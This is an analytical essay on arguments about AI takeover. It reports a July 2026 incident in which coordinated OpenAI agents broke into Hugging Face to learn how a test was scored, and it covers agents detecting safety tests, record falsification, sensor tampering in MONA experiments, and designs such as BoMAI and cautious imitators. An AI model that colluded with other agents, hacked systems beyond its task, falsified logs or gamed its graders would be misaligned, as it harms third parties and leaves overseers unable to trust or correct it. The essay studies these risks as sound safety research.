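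Current models are weakest at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

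Performance inside companies also lags behind the benchmarks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google on their own research with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Planning a takeover is an extreme case of this, so training would help with it less than with almost anything else. Some parts of such a plan are easy to check, though. For example, an agent can tell immediately whether it has broken into a computer.

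### How well AI systems forecast

An agent that cannot rehearse a plan has to forecast how it would go. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI programs and professional forecasters, and these are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The professionals won the early contests, but AI has improved so quickly that those results are a poor guide to current systems.

The outcome of a takeover attempt would be much harder to forecast than the events in such contests. Forecasters there can usually study similar past events, and what they do does not affect the outcome. An agent planning a takeover would have no earlier cases to study and would have to predict how people would react to its own actions. Professional forecasters have no track record on that kind of question, so even an agent that forecast as well as they do might be unable to tell a plan with a 90% chance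 of success from one with a 50% chance.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in, and METR published their report on 26 August. The incident is the best available evidence about how current agents search for a plan, judge it and carry it out together.

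OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to break into programs using a specified security flaw. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a system that OpenAI used to supply them with software.

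On 8 July, one agent started a message board there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier runs that would show how the test was scored. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers.

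The attack lost momentum without anyone having to stop it. By the morning of 12 July, many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the remaining agents had found little about scoring. Entries on the message board continue until 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy that the investigators used. OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had already used similar boards during training, from May onwards, and that its own systems stayed compromised after 13 July.

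The agents searched much better as a group than any of them could have alone. One agent coordinated the work by handing out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. Together they reached goals that METR thinks even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A time horizon measured on single agents can therefore underestimate what many agents could do together.

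The agents could also learn by trial and error in a way that an agent attempting takeover could not. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and one told an agent that it had no score left to lose. The threshold calculation predicts the same pattern, because an agent that expects almost no further reward gives up little by taking a large risk. But an agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing from helping the others, so the volunteers seem to have had another motive too, perhaps a habit of cooperating. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work together in certain cases.

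Their judgement was poor. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had a general method for producing the secret codes that the test required. They did not rely on it because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified flaw. They spent days looking for a way around this supposed check and broke into another company in the process. An agent that is too pessimistic about a plan can still do harm, because it may go on to try something worse.

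The agents were better at carrying out their plans, though not consistently. They got deep into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that hosted their message board. They also worked out how to falsify parts of their own records. About 7% of the records in the investigators' set contain falsified entries, all of them small tests that the investigators found easy to spot. But the agents' attempts to coordinate sometimes ended in conflict.

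All this falls far short of takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their runs ended when their budgets did. METR describes no attempt to stop people from switching them off. In every case METR saw where agents discussed altering their records, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Seizing one company's computers for a few days is also very different from holding power stations, chip factories and governments against people trying to take them back.

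These agents may be closer to being able to take over than to wanting to. If hundreds of agents will break into a company to learn how a test is scored, agents with a larger aim could use the same skills to pursue it. The investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to answer that question. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

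The investigation also shows how much people already depend on AI to oversee AI. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making many errors, including a tendency to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

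### Why tests cannot settle the matter

Researchers could test directly whether an agent would carry out a workable takeover plan by giving it one, but if the agent carried it out, the test would cause a real catastrophe.

Even much narrower tests have been hard to contain. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. These measures make tests safer, but restricting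 internet access also makes them less realistic.

Testing an agent with a fake opportunity to take over is safe, but it is only informative if the agent believes the opportunity is real. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a test's data, or in how its tools respond, can reveal that it is a test, and a model that notices them may behave as the testers hope.

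A reward maximiser that suspects it is being tested may decline a plan that would work. Suppose the plan would certainly succeed if the opportunity were real, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the opportunity is fake and that trying would get it shut down. The plan then has only a 50% chance of success, so an agent that requires a 90% chance declines. Its developers see the same good behaviour they would see from an agent with no interest in takeover. A refusal in a test is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is safe, although an attempt is strong evidence that it is dangerous.

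The same suspicion protects people as long as the agent cannot tell fake opportunities from real ones. Suppose developers create 99 fake opportunities for every real one. An agent that cannot tell them apart has at most a 1% chance of success if it tries, so it never should. Now suppose it learns to recognise 99.9% of the fakes and never mistakes a real opportunity for a fake. For every real opportunity, it mistakes only about 0.1 fakes for real, so an opportunity that looks real to it is real about 91% of the time, which is just enough for a threshold of 90%. The agent would pass nearly every test and still try to take over when a real opportunity came.

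Developers therefore also watch what agents do outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, and it runs other agents that look for misbehaviour. Such monitoring avoids the problem of staged opportunities, but it works only if the monitor can follow what an agent is doing and why. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models and reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

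## Designs that make a premise false, and what they cost

If neither tests nor monitoring can show that a capable reward maximiser is safe, developers could build a different kind of agent that the takeover argument does not apply to. Cohen has spent much of his research looking for such designs, "with some success" according to his profile on the website of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Each design is meant to make a different premise false and leaves most of the others unchanged.

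| Design | What it changes | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed agent | Reward stops before the agent can affect the outside world | Power over the world brings more reward |
| One-step training | Training ignores the reward that later steps bring | The agent has a long horizon |
| Present reward function | The agent rates the future by today's rule | Seizing the reward channel gets the agent more of what it wants |
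| Imitation | The agent does what it predicts a person would do | The agent picks plans for their reward |
| Base policy | The agent pays a penalty for unusual behaviour | The agent will use any plan that brings more reward |

### A sealed room and a short episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a reward maximiser that has no use for power over the world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step brings a reward of 0.

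Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns 0.8 units of reward per step. At step 40, it could persuade the operator to go out and seize a power station for it. The episode would end when the operator left, so the agent would finish with 32 units instead of 80. Whatever the operator did outside would come too late to change that total.

This arrangement is not enough by itself, because the agent has to learn what its reward depends on and could get it wrong. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and the agent might conclude that its reward is the cell's final value, even if someone changes it after the episode. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the cell. So the uncertainty about reward that Cohen's two-model argument relies on can restore the motive for takeover even when episodes are short.

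Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising hypotheses for the memory they use during an episode. If the outside world is in effect frozen until the door opens, the agent only has to keep track of the room, but it has to keep track of more if outside events can affect the reward. Each memory cell a hypothesis uses multiplies its starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, twenty extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

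The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that makes outside power useful takes more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a public leaderboard of game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. It calls on the mentor when it expects to learn a lot. The authors prove that it does this less and less, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better. Given enough data about cancer, for example, it might propose treatments that no person had thought of.

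Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. Its safety guarantee also covers only the long run. For the early period, the paper argues informally that well before the agent knew enough about the outside world to make plans there, it would have learned that an open door ends its reward.

The agent also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. The authors consider this tolerable because people can survive a wrong answer and try again, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. If the agent threatened to cause harm outside, the operator could leave and do nothing. That works against a threat the operator recognises, but an operator who carried out a faulty design in good faith could still do damage, and the agent would have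 no reason to prevent it.

BoMAI gives up a lot of capability. An agent in a sealed room can't browse the internet, run a laboratory or manage a company, which are among the main things companies want agents for. The operator also has to judge its work before seeing whether it succeeds.

### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, shorten the horizon without the sealed room. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward many steps later. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, strengthens an action only for what it earns at that step. So that the agent still learns to work towards distant goals, an overseer adds a score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task:

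- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later reward
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

Suppose that copying itself to a hidden server loses an agent 0.1 units of reward now and brings 100 units later. Ordinary training credits the copying with 99.9. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no good reason for the copy gives it no approval, even without recognising the plan it is part of, so the action scores −0.1.

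Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three test environments, giving both methods the same reward information in each.

In the coding test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests.

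In the loan test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely penalised it. When the researchers switched the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

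The third environment is closest to the takeover argument, because the agent can tamper with a sensor. In a simple grid world, the agent gets 1 unit for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for any move that doesn't. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in. Even if that takes 15 extra moves, the agent loses 0.15 for those moves and gains 1 unit for the second box. Agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera, but the one-step agent did not.

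MONA stops working if approval depends on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the summary's tone. Approval therefore has to be based on what the overseer expects, which also limits the agent's capability. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

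MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers. Designers have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable damage, which becomes harder as agents become more capable. Even if training doesn't reward long-range cheating, a model could still cheat to pursue a long-term goal it had picked up elsewhere, perhaps from human text.

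These results are encouraging but come from small experiments. Both language-model tests had only two steps, whereas a takeover might need thousands. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still find and fix most cheating. That advice may already be out of date. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored, which is the kind of multi-step cheating that MONA is designed to discourage.

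### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent can have a long horizon and still gain nothing by changing its reward rule. An ordinary reward maximiser expects to receive whatever reward the future rule gives, so it benefits from switching to one that gives more. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that instead rate every possible future by the current rule, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

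A grid world containing rocks and a diamond illustrates this. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but their initial rule mistakenly gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the rule, or change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. With two rocks and one diamond, an ordinary reward maximiser makes both rewards +1, moves everything to the goal area and collects a reward of 3 per step. An agent that judges outcomes by the current rule rates that outcome at 1, because the diamond still counts as −1. It rates moving only the rocks at 2, so it doesn't use the tiles.

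Whether the agent lets people correct it depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If it foresees that a new rule would make it start collecting diamonds, it avoids the user, because collecting diamonds would be a bad result under the present rule. It wants to keep its goal but has no wish to tamper. Pope described the same motive when he said an AI would want to control its reward button. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if it would always follow the present rule. Such an agent neither avoids the user nor seeks them out, so people can change its goal.

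This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the current reward function rates situations regardless of which reward function is installed. The agent also doesn't prepare for a new goal, so it might use up something it would need after people changed its reward function.

The agent could still feed the rule false information, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward rule to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the camera image. An agent that had taped up the pictures would know there were no new diamonds, so it would gain nothing. In Cohen's magic box example, an agent that put a piece of paper in front of the lens would also gain nothing. But the designers would have to find the part of the agent's beliefs that represents the number on the box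 and read it correctly. If they misread it, the agent could learn to produce beliefs that score well for the wrong reasons.

The paper also considers agents that treat human feedback as evidence about a goal they can't alter. Such agents have no reason to falsify the evidence, but they might interrogate people by force to get more of it.

Everitt and colleagues establish these results with causal diagrams and small examples, and leave practical, large-scale algorithms for later work. Their designs may need more computation, but they don't obviously give up as much capability as a short horizon does. They also protect against fewer dangers, since an agent that wants as many rocks as possible under today's rule could still find it useful to control every quarry, and the paper sets such side effects aside. Removing the motive to seize the reward channel therefore defeats Cohen's narrower argument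 but not Omohundro's broader one, that power helps with almost any goal.

### Imitating people

A designer could avoid the pursuit of reward altogether by building an imitation learner, which trains on records of what people did and then acts as it predicts a person would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such a system would be very unlikely to take over and cause human extinction, however advanced it was. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they gained it. A system that took over and caused extinction would therefore be imitating people very badly, which its training discourages.

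The weak point is that no human has ever had a reliable plan for controlling everyone else, so nobody has data on what people would do with one. The history of dictatorship suggests that some would use it. An imitator in that position would have to guess what a human would do. Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction is stronger, since even people who want to rule seldom want everyone dead, but it doesn't rule out a takeover that leaves everyone alive.

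A different defence is that a good imitator would not come up with a superhuman plan, because it does only what people could do. Its safety then comes from its limited abilities, and the protection would shrink if a company ran a million copies at many times human speed.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers people who expect something inside the imitator to develop goals of its own. One of their arguments is that "achieve this in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so the imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to account for all its data, and no one in the data took over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A system clever enough to take over should be able to tell the two ideas apart.

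Another worry is that the imitator might treat its output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator is predicting what a human author would write, and a human author can describe such an AI winning but can't write a plan that would work in reality. They add that the imitator may need to work out a plan in order to predict a person who is planning, but it can work out which emails would get a factory built without sending them.

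They also consider an argument adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which a hidden planner inside the network imitates people during training so it can pursue its own goal later. They reply that the network must already contain a part that predicts human behaviour, and that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve that part's output. That job requires no intelligence, so further training should repurpose the planner's share of the network for something more useful. They admit that this reply is not conclusive.

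Training a system to imitate people removes more of the takeover argument than giving it a short horizon does, because an imitator does not choose plans for their results. Imitation also gives up the main reason for using reinforcement learning, which is to find better methods than people use.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers try to combine imitation with training on reward. They start with a model that imitates human text, called the base policy, then train it on reward while penalising it for behaving too differently from the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the method behind all the leading language models of the time, and shows that it may restrain a very capable agent much less than one would expect.

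The penalty is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent is certain to follow a course of action that the base policy would follow with probability q, the penalty is

ln(1/q)

in units called nats. A course of action with a one in a million chance under the base policy costs about 14 nats. One with no chance at all costs an infinite amount, so no finite limit on the penalty would allow it.

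The base policy only imitates a trusted person. If it were that person, and the person would never disable a security system, the agent could therefore never disable one either. But in a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful imitator gives a small probability to the person doing something strange. The agent can then take a strange action and incur only a finite penalty. Its behaviour stays fairly close to the imitator's, even though the person would never act that way.

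The theorem of Cohen and colleagues puts an upper limit on how large that penalty has to be. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person as AIXI weighs hypotheses about the world, favouring shorter programs. Every hypothesis about how the person behaves has a twin that makes the same predictions until some particular new event happens, and from then on predicts actions that bring nearly the most reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra binary digits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's.

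When the event happens, the agent can start acting like the twin. Switching adds about 14 nats to its penalty. After that, the imitator assigns increasing probability to the new behaviour, so continuing adds very little more. A strict enough limit on the total penalty would prevent this, but would also leave the agent little room to improve on the base policy.

More training data helps extremely slowly. It makes some new events familiar, but other simple events remain new. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

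The theorem gives a strong result only if the event and the reward rule are both simple to describe. It shows that the penalty permits some policy with nearly the highest expected reward, but that policy might be harmless. To argue that a takeover would follow, Cohen and colleagues also assume that only unsafe strategies bring nearly maximal reward permanently and that the agent is clever enough to recognise them. If a takeover attempt is too likely to fail, honest work may have the highest expected reward, in which case a weak penalty does no harm.

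### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A separate program rated how positive each student reply was, and that rating was the teacher's reward. The base policy was Mixtral itself. The researchers fixed the teacher's total penalty at either 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

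An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. When allowed a penalty of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. It incurred most of the penalty in the first few turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the penalty. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. When allowed only 10 nats, it moved towards silence but couldn't stay silent throughout within the limit.

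Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in about 89% of cases and than the 10-nat teacher's in about 85%.

A penalty of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it, as the theory predicts. In longer conversations, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. Developers who watch only the average penalty per token could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour.

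The experiment supports the claim that a maximiser can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with little penalty. It does not test whether the highest-reward plans in the real world are similarly simple. Silence was easy to describe for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earned. Mixtral is also far weaker than today's models, and the result was poor teaching, not anything dangerous.

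The result doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation either. An imitator acting alone would hardly ever do something to which it assigns a probability of one in a million, whereas a maximiser looks for that behaviour and makes it routine.

### An imitator that asks for help

The alternative Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious imitator. An ordinary one averages the hypotheses it finds plausible. Theirs gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it, and uses the probability left over to ask a person for help. With invented figures for two equally plausible hypotheses:

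| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Ordinary imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Wait | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Turn off the monitoring | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

An agent kept close to the ordinary imitator can turn off the monitoring with a divergence of only 2.3 nats. If its base policy is the cautious imitator instead, the divergence is infinite. This is because the ordinary imitator averages over hypotheses, so a strange one like the twin can raise the probability of turning off the monitoring, while the cautious imitator takes the minimum, which an added hypothesis can't raise.

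If the truth about the trusted person is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so the penalty for departing from the imitator is at least as strict as the penalty for departing from the person. Cohen and colleagues show that designers can make the probability that the truth stays on the list forever as close to certainty as they like by making the list long enough. A longer list means more disagreement among the hypotheses, so the agent asks for help more often. But Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda showed earlier that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite. If that sum were 1, for example, there could be at most 1,000 steps at which the agent had a 10% or higher chance of asking.

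An agent with this design still plans over a long horizon and still seeks reward. It could find a workable plan for takeover, but it could not carry out any plan that required something its human demonstrators would never do. That protection depends on choosing good demonstrators and on how they would behave in situations they had never faced.

Nobody has built such an imitator, because no one knows how to compute it at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to rely on that method where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility. They expect the design to give "decently-superhuman performance" at best. It would also need people available to answer its queries, a serious drawback for a company that wants agents to work unattended.

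### Safer designs in a race

In his March 2026 talk, Cohen named pessimism (the principle behind the cautious imitator), human imitation and myopia (a short horizon) as ways to solve the problem. He said that all three appear to unavoidably reduce a system's capability, and that international coordination will therefore be needed to avoid a race to the bottom.

In the MONA coding test, the safer agent wrote better code, so a customer who could judge the code properly would have preferred it. But it scored worse on the measure used in training, so a company that looked only at that measure would have chosen the agent that cheated. The pressure to use unsafe designs therefore depends partly on how well companies can tell good work from work that only scores well. Where they can tell, as in Go, ordinary reinforcement learning keeps its advantage and Cohen's concern fully applies.

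In the 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen and colleagues propose laws that would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to a published abstract of the article, the proposal also includes mandatory reporting. By the article's definition, a pure imitator or an agent with a short enough horizon would remain legal.

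Any such law has to define which agents are capable enough to be banned, and if tests can't determine that, regulators need another measure. One option is the amount of computing power used in training, but *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, objects that this misses agents whose ability comes mainly from computation they do while working. It proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they can take without human involvement.

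It may also be hard to tell which systems are long-term planners. A company could train a language model on reward for years without producing one if Turner is right, but varied training could produce one unintentionally if Cohen is right. A law based on how developers designed a system could miss a planner that nobody meant to build, and a law that covered all reinforcement learning would ban many harmless systems.

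The case for a ban rests on there being a serious chance that some agents would attempt takeover and no reliable way to tell which. People who think takeover is seldom an agent's best plan could object that a ban gives up a great deal, such as agents that run medical research for years, to prevent something few of those agents would attempt, but the case does not depend on most of them attempting it.

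The most common practical objection is that a country that banned such agents would fall behind countries that did not. In the discussion of *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a question on the forum LessWrong about banning human-level AI, one commenter thought it optimistic to expect even 20 years before foreign rivals attacked such a country with AI-driven weapons. This is an argument against acting alone, which Cohen accepts in calling for international coordination. It also depends on the rivals staying in control of their own agents. If the takeover argument is sound, a country that built such agents first would endanger itself along with everyone else, so it would have its own reason to join an agreement. But that reason will persuade only governments that already find the argument convincing.
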